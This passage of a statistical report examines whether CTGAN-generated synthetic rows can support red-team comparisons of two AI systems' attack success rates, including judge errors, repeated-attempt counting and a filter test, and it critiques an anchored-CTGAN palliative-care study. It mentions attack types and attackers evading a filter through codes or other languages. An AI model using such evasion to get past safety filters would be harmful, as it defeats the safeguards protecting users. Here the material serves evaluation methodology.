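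A safety team would also be asking a harder question than whether a combination of personal characteristics occurs in a city, which a large enough survey will settle. Testers can try almost any attack on System B, but they need to know how often it works. The 417 failures among ten thousand synthetic rows are therefore conjectures about where the systems might fail, and the team shouldn't list any of them as incidents.

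### How CTGAN treats small groups

Rare categories can also disappear from the synthetic table. *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* (Yavo, Khoury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a repair for CTGAN and similar generators. For each category missing from the synthetic table, the software retrains the upper layers of a copy of the generator on the real rows in that category, then adds the copy's output to the synthetic table.

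If a category has fewer than ten real rows, the software adds random rows from the whole table to reach ten. For the five failures, it would retrain on those failures and five other sessions, nearly all of them passes. If only one failure was severe, nine of the ten rows used to restore the "severe" category would be unrelated sessions. The repair also can't restore a category that the real table never contained.

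Synthetic data can keep every category and still have inaccurate rows within a category. In *Probabilistic Versus Deep Generative Models*, Alattal, Draghi and colleagues (2026) trained CTGAN 150 times on each of two health tables that recorded patients' ethnicity. CTGAN kept each ethnic group's share of the table nearly correct. On the larger table, with 10,000 records, overall performance also held up fairly well. Random forest classifiers had an AUROC of 0.88 when trained on real rows and 0.85 when trained on CTGAN's rows.

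The results for individual groups were much less accurate. Alattal and colleagues used a ratio that compares how often a classifier makes correct and mistaken positive predictions in two groups. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment. With real training data, the largest deviation they report for the random forest is 23%. With training rows from CTGAN and two other GANs, some ratios comparing Black patients with the underrepresented Asian group were 40% to 90% too high, and some comparing patients in the "Other" category with the Asian group were 50% to 70% too low.

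The second table, with 1,879 diabetes records and 44 columns, gave worse results. Accuracy fell from 0.906 with real rows to 0.545 with CTGAN's rows, and AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. CTGAN may do better when used as intended. The researchers converted every category to a number between 0 and 1 before training, which may have bypassed CTGAN's special handling of categories, and they left its settings at the defaults.

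The review *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) recommends checking synthetic data separately for each subgroup, because an overall score can hide problems in the small ones. It also warns that generators may be more likely to memorise records from underrepresented groups. The smallest group of interest in the two-system table is System B's failures, and the team can't check whether the synthetic ones have the right mix of attack types because it has only one real failure to compare them with.

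### One generator for both systems, or one for each

Comparing two systems takes many more sessions than setting a limit for one. Kaur calculates that 299 prompts without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence. Testers need about 4,670 prompts per system for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. A team with 60 sessions per system has far fewer than that, and would also have to decide whether to train one CTGAN on data from both systems or a separate one for each.

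A single generator treats the system as one more column, and it can blur the difference between System A and System B with little effect on its training score. If both systems failed in 4.2% of the synthetic sessions, the synthetic table would differ from the real one by the equivalent of 3 rows in 120, which a critic would have trouble detecting.

Xu (2026), in *Generative Synthetic Data for Causal Inference*, shows why even a model trained directly to predict outcomes has little reason to get a difference right. Ignoring the other columns and the unavoidable noise, the prediction loss is

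(error in the overall rate)² + π(1 − π) × (error in the difference)²

where π is the share of sessions run on System A. With equal numbers of sessions, π(1 − π) is 1/4, and for a 90–10 split it is only 0.09. Giving both systems the overall rate would make the error in the difference 5 percentage points, but it would increase the total squared error, including noise, by only about 1.6%.

In Xu's simulations, the true treatment effect was 0.418. When a GAN generated the whole table, one standard estimator had a mean squared error of 0.185, slightly more than the 0.175 from reporting no effect every time. The error fell to 0.011 when the GAN generated only the background columns and separately fitted models supplied the treatments and outcomes. Squared error doesn't show whether the estimates were too low or too high, but Decruyenaere and colleagues found that a tuned CTGAN shrank similar effects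 almost to zero. *OncoSynth* (2026), a generator for cancer records, also models treatment and survival in sequence, and reduced the error in estimated treatment effects by up to 66% compared with existing generators.

Training a separate CTGAN for each system prevents this blurring, because each generator is trained on only one system's records. But if the difference in the real sessions arose by chance, the two generators will reproduce it. The split in the two-system table has a p-value of 0.36, so it could easily be due to chance, and nothing in the training would detect that.

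The table below shows how an analyst might read 6,000 synthetic sessions per system under each approach. The intervals come from the simple formula, which counts every row as an observation.

| Data | System A | System B | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 real sessions each | 6.7% | 1.7% | 5.0 (−2.1 to 12.1) |
| Separate generators, exact copies of the rates | 6.7% | 1.7% | 5.0 (4.3 to 5.7) |
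| One generator, difference halved | 5.4% | 2.9% | 2.5 (1.8 to 3.2) |
| One generator, difference lost | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.0 (−0.7 to 0.7) |

The three synthetic results contradict one another, but each has an interval about a tenth as wide as the interval from the real data. All three differences lie well inside the real interval, so the team can't use the 120 sessions to determine which is closest to the truth.

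Separate generators also differ because of random variation in training. If this variation gives each generator's failure rate a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, as in the earlier example, the difference between two generators would have a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. Even if the two systems had identical records, their generators' failure rates would differ by 5 points or more about 38% of the time. System B's generator would be especially unreliable, because all its training data on failures would come from one session.

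Blurring can help when the systems are similar, because moving both estimates towards a shared rate makes them more accurate on average, as partial pooling did for the small cells. But the amount of blurring in CTGAN depends on the network's settings and on when training stops, and nobody using the synthetic table would know how much there was.

### When two attack success rates can be compared

A generator that copied both systems perfectly would also copy any flaw in the original comparison. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, two attack success rates are comparable only if the tests pursue the same kinds of goals, define failure the same way, and count success over repeated attempts the same way. The judge, whether a person or another AI model, must also make the same errors on both systems.

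The first of these conditions can fail when some of the "harmful" requests are harmless. One widely used set of 160 prompts includes a question about tips for using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten prompts in its political category and found that answering one would clearly break the relevant OpenAI policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. If System A's testers had used more harmless prompts than System B's, System A might have had a higher failure rate because it answered ordinary questions.

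The way testers count repeated attempts can make an even larger difference. In a study that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise, one attack method had a success rate of 89% and another had 31%. The first method generated 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, whereas the second generated only one. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain requests, without any attack, to the model Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each. At a setting that makes responses more random, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once.

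A much smaller discrepancy could explain the whole two-system table. Suppose both systems fail on 1.7% of attempts, but the testers made one attempt per session on System B and up to four on System A. System A's expected failure rate per session would then be 1 − 0.983⁴, or about 6.6%, almost exactly the rate in the table. If the team didn't record the number of attempts, no one could detect the problem from either the real or the synthetic rows.

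Published failure rates can be ambiguous about what was counted. Kaur discusses the Claude 2 model card, which reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so the rate per response could be anywhere from 0.24%, if each of the four prompts produced one harmful response, to 1.2%, if all five responses to each were harmful. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends reporting the counting rule with every attack success rate.

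### Errors by the judge

Even with identical goals and counting rules, a judge can make two equally safe systems look different. If a is the true failure rate, the expected attack success rate is

ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge identifies. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe sessions that it marks as failures.

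In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The expected rates based on its judgments are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more real failures on one system and raises more false alarms on the other. Checking that a judge has the same overall accuracy on both systems is therefore not enough to make the comparison valid.

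False alarms matter most when failures are rare, because nearly all sessions are safe. Suppose System A and System B both truly fail in 2% of sessions, and the judge catches 90% of real failures on each. It never mistakes a safe reply from System B for a failure. But it does so for 5% of safe sessions with System A, perhaps because System A repeats the harmful request before refusing it. The expected rates are

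- System A: 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 6.7%
- System B: 0.90 × 0.02 + 0 × 0.98 = 1.8%

These are again close to the rates in the two-system table, and about three of System A's four failures would be false alarms.

Judges make such errors in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreaking study in which a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge reversed the order, with 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. The attack's creators also noticed that their judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful response, which rarely happened with other models.

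Synthetic rows would copy the judge's errors. If separate generators reproduced the rates of 6.7% and 1.8% in 6,000 rows each, the naive interval for the difference would run from about 4.2 to 5.6 points, even though the true difference was zero. Six thousand real sessions with the same judge would mislead the team just as badly. But real sessions leave transcripts that the team can check, and the hundreds of synthetic failures have none. Rereading the five sessions that the judge marked as failures might take an afternoon, though the team would also have to read a sample of the passes to find any failures the judge had missed.

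### Choosing what to test next

Synthetic failures can still suggest combinations for testers to try. The team doesn't need these suggestions for the two-system table, where it can see which of the 12 combinations is empty. But a table with ten attack types, eight languages, five tools and two lengths would have 800 combinations for each system. A team that can't test all of them could start with the untried combinations that have the highest synthetic failure rates.

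A regression on the real sessions or an experienced tester could also rank the combinations, so CTGAN would be worth using only if it did better than both. The Montreal results suggest that many of the combinations it generates would reveal no failures. They would also be only new mixtures of known attacks, so the team would still need people to invent new attacks. Testing a wrong suggestion wastes only the sessions spent on it, though, whereas counting it as a failure would damage the results.

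Twenty real sessions are often enough for a first look at a combination of conditions. If the system fails 10% of the time under those conditions, and the sessions are independent, the team has an 88% chance of seeing at least one failure. If all twenty sessions pass, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is still about 14%, so the team couldn't conclude that the system is safe under those conditions.

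The new sessions are real evidence, but the team can't just add them to the old ones to estimate the overall failure rate. Suppose testers run 20 long role-play attacks on System B and 4 succeed. Adding these to the original 1 failure in 60 sessions would give 5 in 80, or 6.3%. If long role-play attacks make up only 5% of the sessions the team wants to describe, the correctly weighted overall rate is 0.95 × 1.7% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 2.6%.

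## Causal claims from synthetic rows anchored to real baselines

A safety team may also want to know whether a change to an AI system made it safer. Suppose developers add a filter to System A that checks each reply before sending it, and the team can run only a few dozen sessions to find out whether the filter lowers the failure rate. An ordinary CTGAN could easily blur or exaggerate the difference between sessions with and without the filter. With anchoring, the analyst copies some columns of each synthetic row from a real record, usually the ones that describe the situation before the treatment, and the generator fills in only the rest.

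The most developed published case for this method comes from research on bereavement. In *Synthesizing the Counterfactual*, Grassi, Molinari and colleagues (2026) used anchored CTGAN rows to estimate whether palliative care for a dying person affects the surviving spouse's depression. They present the method as a way to rescue causal studies with too few participants.

### What a causal claim needs

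The effect of a filter on a session is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Each session happens only once, so researchers compare groups instead, and the comparison gives the effect only under certain assumptions. Amad, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Generation and Evaluation of Synthetic Data for Downstream Medical Causal Inference*, list the usual ones:

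- Consistency means that the recorded outcome is the one the recorded treatment produced. Sessions marked "filter on" must all have used the same working filter.
- Overlap means that every kind of case could have ended up in either group. If testers switched the filter on for every role-play attack, they would have no unfiltered role-play sessions for comparison.
- Unconfoundedness means that no hidden factor influences both the treatment and the outcome. If the most skilled testers chose to attack the unfiltered system, it would fail more often even if the filter did nothing.

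Random assignment balances hidden factors on average, which a generator cannot do. Amad and colleagues point out that if the real data violate one of these assumptions, faithful synthetic data will almost surely violate it too.

Researchers who can't assign treatments at random often use difference-in-differences, which compares changes rather than levels. Suppose the average depression score rises from 3.5 to 4.7 among spouses whose partners had palliative care, and from 3.0 to 5.0 among the others. The increases are 1.2 and 2.0, so the estimated effect is −0.8. The 0.5-point difference at the start cancels out, as would any other constant difference between the groups, even an unmeasured one.

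Difference-in-differences assumes parallel trends, meaning that the treated and untreated groups' scores would have changed by the same amount without the treatment. Nobody can observe this, but researchers can check whether the groups' scores moved in parallel during earlier periods. In matched difference-in-differences, they first pair each treated person with a similar untreated one.

### Palliative care and the surviving spouse

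Grassi and colleagues used the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe (SHARE), which interviews people aged 50 and over about every two years and measures depression on a scale from 0 to 12. Their treated group consists of survivors whose partners had hospice or palliative care in the last four weeks of life. For the control group, they started with 9,275 survivors whose partners had standard care and kept only the 529 who said that palliative care had been needed or wanted but was unavailable or too expensive. The restriction was sensible because people whose partners had no need for palliative care would have made a poor comparison.

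They then generated synthetic survivors in four steps.

1. They put all of a survivor's interviews into one row, lined up around the partner's death.
2. They drew 3,220 real baselines for each group at random, with replacement. A baseline, which they call a skeleton, includes the survivor's age, gender and socioeconomic status, the partner's cause of death, and the survivor's depression score at the last interview before the death.
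3. CTGAN generated the depression scores and other changing details for two earlier interviews and three later ones. The software rounded the scores to whole numbers and kept them within the real range.
4. They matched treated survivors with controls on baseline depression, age and socioeconomic measures, then estimated the difference-in-differences at each interview.

The results were as follows. A negative effect means less depression with palliative care.

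| Interview | Depression scores in synthetic rows | Estimated effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third before the death | generated | −0.125 | 0.213 |
| Second before | generated | −0.045 | 0.120 |
| Last before | real | reference point | |
| First after | generated | +0.218 | 0.107 |
| Second after | generated | −0.466 | 0.129 |
| Third after | generated | −0.763 | 0.200 |

Grassi and colleagues conclude that palliative care makes the loss more intense at first, because couples openly confront the coming death, but leads to a better recovery in later years.

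The last estimate, −0.763, is large. Using the same survey, Zai (2025) found in *The Mental Health Consequences of Spousal Bereavement* that losing a spouse adds up to 1.5 depressive symptoms and that people adapt relatively quickly. The estimated reduction is about half of that peak, and it appears roughly four to six years after the death, when most survivors should have little bereavement-related depression left to reduce. An effect of this size is still possible, but it needs strong evidence.

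### Whether the synthetic survivors repaired the matching

Grassi and colleagues first tried matched difference-in-differences on the real survivors. It failed because the groups' depression scores already differed significantly in the earlier interviews, so the trends were not parallel. In the synthetic data, these earlier differences were small and not statistically significant.

They acknowledge that this looks paradoxical, since a generator that faithfully copied the real data should also copy the failure. They attribute the failure to poor matching. With so few real people to choose from, the matching algorithm had to pair survivors who were not alike, and these pairs then followed different paths. In their view, CTGAN filled the gaps between real people with realistic "twins", which allowed close matches and restored the parallel trends.

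The objections below are this report's own, based on checking this argument against the paper's tables and methods, unless another source is cited.

The main problem is that anchored rows cannot fill gaps in the baseline data used for matching. Every synthetic control has a baseline copied from one of the 529 real controls, and each real baseline appears about six times in the synthetic group. The matching variables, which were baseline depression, age and socioeconomic measures, were all copied. If no real control was an 80-year-old with high wealth and a depression score of 2, no synthetic control was either.

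Having six copies can improve the matching if the algorithm uses each control only once, because several treated survivors can then share the same good match. But researchers can get the same result from the real data by matching with replacement, which lets one control serve in several pairs. This also directly tests the paper's explanation. If poor matching caused the failure, matching with replacement should improve the earlier trends while using only real depression scores.

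The group sizes don't fit the explanation well either. The treated group is described as sparse in the abstract, and the shortage there as particularly severe in the text, but the table of baseline characteristics lists 3,220 treated survivors and 529 controls. The number of treated survivors with enough interviews may be much lower, but the paper doesn't give it. If the table is right, the synthetic treated group is no larger than the real one. Because baselines were drawn with replacement, it would include those of only about 63% of the real treated survivors.

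The same table shows only moderate differences between the groups. The treated survivors were two years older on average, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and their baseline depression scores were almost identical (3.55 and 3.50). The largest gap was in the partner's cause of death, which was cancer for 47% of the treated group and 33% of the control group. Some combinations of characteristics may still have been hard to match, but the averages give little sign of poor overlap between the groups.

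### What the anchors leave to the generator

A result from Xu shows how much anchoring can protect. For outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1, the error in an average treatment effect is at most

2 × (distance between real and synthetic baselines) + (average error in the treatment effect at each baseline)

The baseline distance is the total variation distance across all the baseline columns together. Anchoring brings it close to zero, apart from chance variation in which records the analyst draws, but does not limit the error in the treatment effect. A generator could produce outcomes that don't depend on the treatment, and the estimated effect would then be zero whatever the true effect was, even if every synthetic survivor had a perfectly realistic baseline.

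Anchoring does have an advantage in training. Xu shows that if a generator weights d baseline columns and one outcome equally, the outcome contributes only 1/(d + 1) of the loss, so a good overall score may mostly reflect realistic baselines. Training an anchored generator can focus on the outcomes. But the generated outcomes have to depend on the anchors, and Grassi and colleagues' published figures suggest that this dependence may have been weak in their generator.

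Their matched model fits a separate average depression level for each person and explains 43% of the variation in the scores, but only 11% after adjustment for the number of levels fitted. The gap between these figures implies that purely random scores would have given about 36% before adjustment. People who are more depressed than others at one interview usually still are at the next, so stable personal levels should explain more of the variation than they do here. The synthetic survivors' scores seem to have had little connection from one interview to another.

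The published standard errors are also too small. The analysis allows for repeated scores from the same synthetic person, but it treats the six or so synthetic controls who share a real baseline as separate people. If we ignore matching and missed interviews, accounting for the limited number of real survivors would roughly double the standard errors, even with an ideal generator. The three estimates after the death would then be about 1.0, 1.7 and 1.8 standard errors from zero instead of 2.0, 3.6 and 3.8, all below the usual threshold of 1.96.

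### Parallel trends in generated data

Grassi and colleagues rely heavily on the parallel trends in the synthetic data. They argue that CTGAN is not trained to produce parallel trends, so if the generator had produced a false benefit from palliative care, the same distortion would also have appeared before the death. They conclude from the absence of earlier differences that the generator preserved the real patterns.

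This would follow only if a generator made the same errors in every column, and there is no reason to expect that. Each interview's scores are in a separate column, and CTGAN can distort one column and not another. Generators also commonly blur differences between groups, which would help the synthetic data pass the test. If the real differences in the two earlier interviews were lost, that loss would make the trends look parallel. Only the last score before the death is real, and a single score can't show a trend.

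The generator's own scores don't support the claim of faithful preservation. On a measure of how well the synthetic data kept the earlier trends, CTGAN scored 0.333, compared with 0.272 for TVAE and 0.238 for a transformer-based TVAE. The paper doesn't explain the scale, but if 1 means perfect preservation, all three did badly. CTGAN matched individual columns best but had the largest error in the correlations between columns. Grassi and colleagues considered individual columns more important because depression scores are so skewed. But a treatment effect is a relationship between columns, so this seems the wrong priority for estimating one. The tuned CTGAN tested by Decruyenaere and colleagues also matched individual columns well, yet it lost the effect of therapy almost completely.

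A higher preservation score wouldn't have strengthened the argument. The real trends were not parallel, so a generator that preserved them better would have been more likely to fail the test for parallel trends.

Grassi and colleagues also used the test to choose the generator for their final estimates. They chose CTGAN because it passed, while TVAE and its transformer version failed. Passing is weaker evidence when researchers try several generators and keep the one that passes. The other two learned from the same survivors with the same anchors, so their failures show how much the earlier trends depended on the choice of network.

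The test result also depends on the number of synthetic rows. In the third interview before the death, the estimated difference was −0.125 with a standard error of 0.213, giving a 95% interval of −0.54 to 0.29. That interval includes pre-death differences larger than the effect reported at the second interview after the death. If the researchers had generated 36,000 synthetic survivors per group instead of 3,220 and the estimate had stayed the same, the usual standard error would have shrunk enough to make −0.125 statistically significant, and the same generator would have failed the test.

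The same problem affects the paper's explanation of its subgroup results. When Grassi and colleagues divided the synthetic survivors by region of Europe, most of the estimates for the period after the death were no longer statistically significant. They see this as proof that such designs need very large samples. But they could have generated as many synthetic survivors as they wanted for each region, and the usual standard errors would have shrunk accordingly without fixing the actual shortage, which was of real bereaved people in each region.

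### The check for hidden causes

Grassi and colleagues recognise that passing the test for parallel trends doesn't guarantee a valid estimate, partly because the test may miss real differences. They therefore added a check developed by the economist Emily Oster. It uses the effect of adding known factors to a model to judge how much a hidden factor could change the answer. In a simplified form, the corrected effect is

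β* = β₁ − δ (β₀ − β₁) (Rmax − R₁) / (R₁ − R₀)

Here β₀ is the estimated effect without the known factors and β₁ is the estimate with them. R₀ and R₁ are the shares of variation that the two models explain, and Rmax is the largest share any model could explain. The number δ is the assumed importance of hidden factors relative to known ones. If known factors explain a lot of the outcome but hardly change the estimated effect, it's reasonable to expect that hidden factors wouldn't change it much either.

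In this study, the share of variation explained was 0.45 both before and after adding the known factors, and the estimates didn't change. Both β₀ − β₁ and R₁ − R₀ are then about zero, so the formula divides roughly zero by roughly zero. The paper reports this as "very robust", with δ above 10. A better conclusion is that the check is uninformative, because known factors that explain no additional variation can't show how much a hidden factor that does explain some might change the estimates.

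The model's structure probably guaranteed this result. It already gives each person a separate average level, which accounts for everything about them that stays constant, such as gender or the partner's cause of death. Age adds nothing new because it rises by exactly two years per interview for everyone. If the known factors were mainly of this kind, adding them could not have changed the estimates.

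The check also used different estimates from the main results. The appendix gives 0.307, −0.225 and −0.637 for the three interviews after the death, instead of 0.218, −0.466 and −0.763, although it labels both sets as matched difference-in-differences. The appendix figures are closer to the paper's unmatched estimates (0.336, −0.228 and −0.623). Another model, which accounts for each person's previous depression score, gives +0.632 at the second interview after the death, the opposite of the claimed recovery. Grassi and colleagues plausibly attribute this to a known bias in such models when there are few interviews per person.

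They concede that synthetic data "cannot create new information", and that a generator will reproduce and may amplify any hidden bias in the original sample. They also accept that a generator can score well by memorising a small, biased sample, and they leave to future research how the number of synthetic rows affects the coverage of standard errors. These points are hard to reconcile with their claim that synthetic survivors rescued an analysis that the real data could not support.

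Palliative care may still affect surviving spouses, and the estimates might even be close to the truth, but the synthetic survivors add no evidence for them.

### Generators that preserve a treatment effect

Grassi and colleagues kept the real baselines and used CTGAN to generate the outcomes. Research on generators designed for causal analysis instead suggests hybrid generators, which use a neural network only for the baselines. One such generator reduced the error in Xu's simulations.

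In *A Technical Exploration of Causal Inference with Hybrid LLM Synthetic Data*, Kim, Xu and Lin (2025) tested this idea on simulated data with a known treatment effect of 0.418. They trained a GAN and a small language model, GPT-2, on 5,740 records with six yes-or-no baseline columns, a treatment and an outcome. In the hybrid versions, random forests trained on the same records supplied the treatments and outcomes. The researchers then estimated the effect by weighting each record according to how likely its treatment was, given its baseline.

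| Data | Estimated effect (truth 0.418) | AUROC of a classifier tested on real data |
|---|---|---|
| Original records | 0.396 | 0.77 |
| GAN, whole rows | −0.038 | 0.46 |
| GAN, hybrid | 0.354 | 0.74 |
| Language model, whole rows | 0.507 | 0.75 |
| Language model, hybrid | 0.430 | 0.75 |

When the GAN generated whole rows, the effect disappeared. The language model's rows were almost as useful for prediction as the original records, but they overstated the effect by about a fifth. The hybrid versions were much more accurate for both the GAN and the language model.

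The hybrid language model's estimate was about 0.011 closer to the truth than the estimate from the original records, but this difference could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues give only one result for each method, without standard errors. With 5,740 records split evenly between treatment and control, the original estimate has a standard error of up to 0.013, which is larger than the difference. The random forests were also trained on the same records, so they added no new information about the effect.

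Their test on real health survey data was less encouraging. Among 2,200 participants, the original estimate was 0.0120 and the hybrid language model's was −0.0004. The sign changed, but both estimates are close to zero, and the researchers say they lacked the resources to train the generators for longer. Classifiers trained on whole rows from the language model did slightly worse than guessing when tested on real data.

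Amad and colleagues built a similar method, STEAM, which generates baselines, treatments and outcomes in separate steps. In a randomised trial, STEAM can use the known assignment probabilities instead of estimating them. The researchers tested STEAM with five generators on three medical datasets, two of which had simulated outcomes, and repeated each test 20 times. They estimated individual treatment effects from each synthetic dataset and measured how far these were from estimates based on the real data. With CTGAN, adding the separate steps reduced the difference from 0.586 to 0.436 on an HIV trial, and from 4.518 to 2.268 on data from a pregnancy study.

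The advantage grew with the number of baseline columns. With 50 baseline columns, the treatment and outcome are only two of 52 columns, so they have little effect on an overall score. Amad and colleagues prove that as the number of baseline columns increases, a common measure of distance between real and synthetic data becomes unable to distinguish a generator that models the outcome well from one that models it badly.

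*OncoSynth* applied the same principle to cancer records. For 37,128 lung cancer patients, the overall treatment effect estimated from its synthetic data differed from the estimate based on the original patients by an average of 0.246, compared with 0.727 for CTGAN. For 17,046 breast cancer patients, the average differences were 0.490 and 1.697. The synthetic datasets were no larger than the originals. The developers want to let researchers study treatments without access to confidential records, so they had no need to add rows.

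### Preserving an effect and adding evidence for it

The measures used for STEAM and OncoSynth show whether synthetic data preserve an effect. A perfect score means the synthetic rows give the same estimate as the real ones, including any benefit that appeared by chance. These studies therefore can't show that synthetic rows give a more accurate estimate than the real sample does.

Xu tested that question separately. In samples of 100 to 500 simulated records, some kinds of people almost always received the same treatment, which made the effect hard to estimate. Xu paired these people with similar synthetic people who received the other treatment. In one version, the model that generated the outcomes was trained only on the small sample. The other version did better, and Xu's explanation implies that its outcome model had extra information. The table gives the typical error in the estimated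 effect for the GAN versions, using the same weighting method as before.

| Data | 100 records | 200 records | 500 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| With synthetic pairs, outcomes learned from the sample alone | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| With synthetic pairs, better-informed outcome model | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Adding synthetic people made the error two to three times as large when the outcome model had learned only from the sample. The method helped only with the better-informed model, and it helped most at 200 records. Each figure comes from only five repetitions, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the versions that used a language model showed the same pattern. Xu concludes that synthetic baselines alone don't solve the problem.

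The bereavement study was in a similar situation, because CTGAN had to learn the outcomes from the same survivors it was supposed to supplement. The data processing inequality implies that those generated outcomes could add no evidence. *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) proves a matching result for standard maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the parameter values that make the data most probable. The proof doesn't cover prediction. Synthetic data from someone else's records can add information, but to calculate correct standard errors, the analyst needs to know how much information those records contained.

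The same real data can also lead to very different estimates depending on the generator. Xu made four synthetic versions of an HIV trial and estimated the effect of treatment on patients' CD4 counts, a measure of immune health. With the weighting method, the estimates were −3.2 for whole rows from a language model and −20.5 for its hybrid version. For CTGAN, they were −2.5 and −13.5. The true effect is unknown, so Xu treats the estimates as diagnostics and doesn't claim that any is correct. A researcher who had made only one of these datasets would not have known that the others gave different estimates.

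Some generators bring in evidence from outside the study. In *Improving Treatment Effect Estimation with LLM-Based Data Augmentation*, Huynh, Piskorz and colleagues use language models to generate each person's outcome under the other treatment. These models were trained on a wide range of text, so they may contain relevant information about the treatment. Any gain would depend on whether that information is correct.

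### Testing a safeguard with anchored sessions

A safety team could copy the bereavement design to test the filter on System A. Suppose the team has 40 attack scripts, each a fixed sequence of prompts, and runs each script once. A month later, it randomly chooses 20 scripts to run with the filter and runs the other 20 without it. The team needs the unfiltered group because other updates to System A might have changed its failure rate in the meantime.

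| Scripts | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|
| 20 run with the filter the second time | 8 (40%) | 3 (15%) |
| 20 run without it both times | 8 (40%) | 7 (35%) |

The failure rate fell by 25 percentage points with the filter and by 5 without it, so the difference-in-differences estimate is −20 points. With so few sessions, the result is weak. Fisher's exact test on the later sessions gives a p-value of 0.27, and the simple 95% interval for the difference runs from −46 to +6 points.

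Now suppose the team draws 1,000 baselines for each group from the 20 real ones, so each appears about 50 times. The anchored columns are the attack type, the number of turns and the first run's result. CTGAN generates the second run's result. If it reproduces the observed rates exactly, 150 synthetic scripts fail with the filter and 350 fail without it. The naive interval for the effect is now −24 to −16 points, so the filter appears to have a large and precisely measured benefit.

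The anchors guarantee that the synthetic scripts have the same attack types and the same 40% initial failure rate as the real ones. But random assignment had already made the groups comparable. The uncertainty came from having only 20 real second-run results in each group, and all the second-run results in the synthetic table are generated from those.

With fewer filtered sessions, the estimated effect would depend even more on the generator. If the team had run only five scripts with the filter and all had passed, the filtered system's failure rate could still be as high as 45%. If it had run none, the baselines would contain no information about the filter, and any effect in the synthetic table would be an artifact of the generator. Adding synthetic results for earlier months to test for parallel trends would not help, because the generator would have produced those trends too.

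Attackers also adapt to safeguards. Someone who notices that the filter blocks certain words may switch to a code or another language. CTGAN can only recombine attacks in the records, so if the team never let testers adapt to the filter, the synthetic rows would show how the filter performs against attackers who don't know it exists.

If a team uses anchored rows, it should at least publish the estimate from the real sessions alone next to the one that includes synthetic rows. *Machine learning models for estimating counterfactuals in a single-arm inflammatory bowel disease study* (2026) reports both kinds of estimate for two drugs, so readers can see how much the synthetic patients changed each result.

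The team has a much better option than bereavement researchers do, because it can run the same script with the filter on and off. Running all 40 scripts both ways would take 80 sessions, the same number as the original design. It would also compare the two versions of System A at the same time, so the team wouldn't need to assume parallel trends.

Suppose the later failure rates are the same as before, so 14 scripts fail without the filter and 6 fail with it. If 4 of them fail both ways, 10 fail only without the filter and 2 fail only with it. The team can concentrate on these 12 scripts, because the others give the same result both ways and so aren't evidence for either version. If the filter made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2, in either direction, would occur about 4% of the time. The p-value falls from 0.27 to 0.04 without any synthetic rows, because each script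 now serves as its own control.

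## How to check whether the generator created the effect

If a table with synthetic rows shows System A failing more often than System B, the difference may come from the systems, chance in the real sessions, or the generator. Synthetic data software usually reports fidelity scores, which measure how closely the synthetic rows resemble the real ones. These scores can expose a broken generator, but they can't separate the three explanations. To separate them, the team has to run its whole procedure, from training to the final p-value, on tables where it knows the right answer.

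### What fidelity scores can miss

The simplest scores compare one column at a time. For a numerical column, such as the number of turns, the usual measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance, which is the largest gap, across all values, between the shares of real and synthetic sessions at or below a value. For a categorical column, the score uses the total variation distance. Pairwise scores compare real and synthetic data on the correlation between two numerical columns, or on how often each combination of categories occurs. *Creation begins with understanding* (2026) uses the package SDMetrics, which averages these measures into one score for columns and one for pairs.

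A synthetic table can score very high and still reverse the real result. Suppose it gives System A 1 failure and System B 4, but otherwise matches the real table. Every column still has a perfect score. The score for the pair "system and outcome" falls only from 1 to 0.95, because 6 of the 120 sessions are in the wrong cell. The average score over all ten pairs of columns is 0.995.

Pairwise scores also miss patterns that involve three columns. If System A failed only under role-play attacks and System B failed equally often but only under hidden instructions, any two of the columns for system, attack type and outcome could look unrelated. All three together would show which attacks each system fails under.

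Another check is to train a classifier to distinguish real rows from synthetic ones. The synthetic rows supposedly pass if the classifier does no better than guessing. *Measuring the Dependency Gap* (Zhang, 2026) replicated earlier evidence that the result depends heavily on the classifier. Zhang took real tables from four datasets and sampled each column independently, which preserved the distribution within each column but removed the relationships between columns. SDMetrics, which uses logistic regression for this test and gives a score of 1 when the classifier can only guess, scored these scrambled tables between 0.978 and 0.998. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees and can use several columns at once, separated the same tables from real data with an AUROC of 0.956 to 0.995.

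XGBoost is the better choice, but *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) found that even this test can barely distinguish good generators from bad ones on small, mostly categorical tables, because these tables have only a few weak relationships for a generator to lose. A red-team table is likely to be small and mostly categorical.

Developers also train a predictive model on synthetic rows and test it on real ones. This test detects a complete loss of relationships well. On a census table, Zhang measured the F1 score for the rarer class, which combines the share of rare cases found with the share of positive predictions that are right. It was 0.709 with real training rows and 0.102 with scrambled ones. But when Zhang shrank a generator's network to an eighth of its width, the measured loss of relationships doubled while the F1 score changed by only 0.002. A good predictive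 score also doesn't guarantee a correct comparison. In simulations by Xu and by Kim and colleagues, rows from a language model predicted real outcomes well but overstated the treatment effect.

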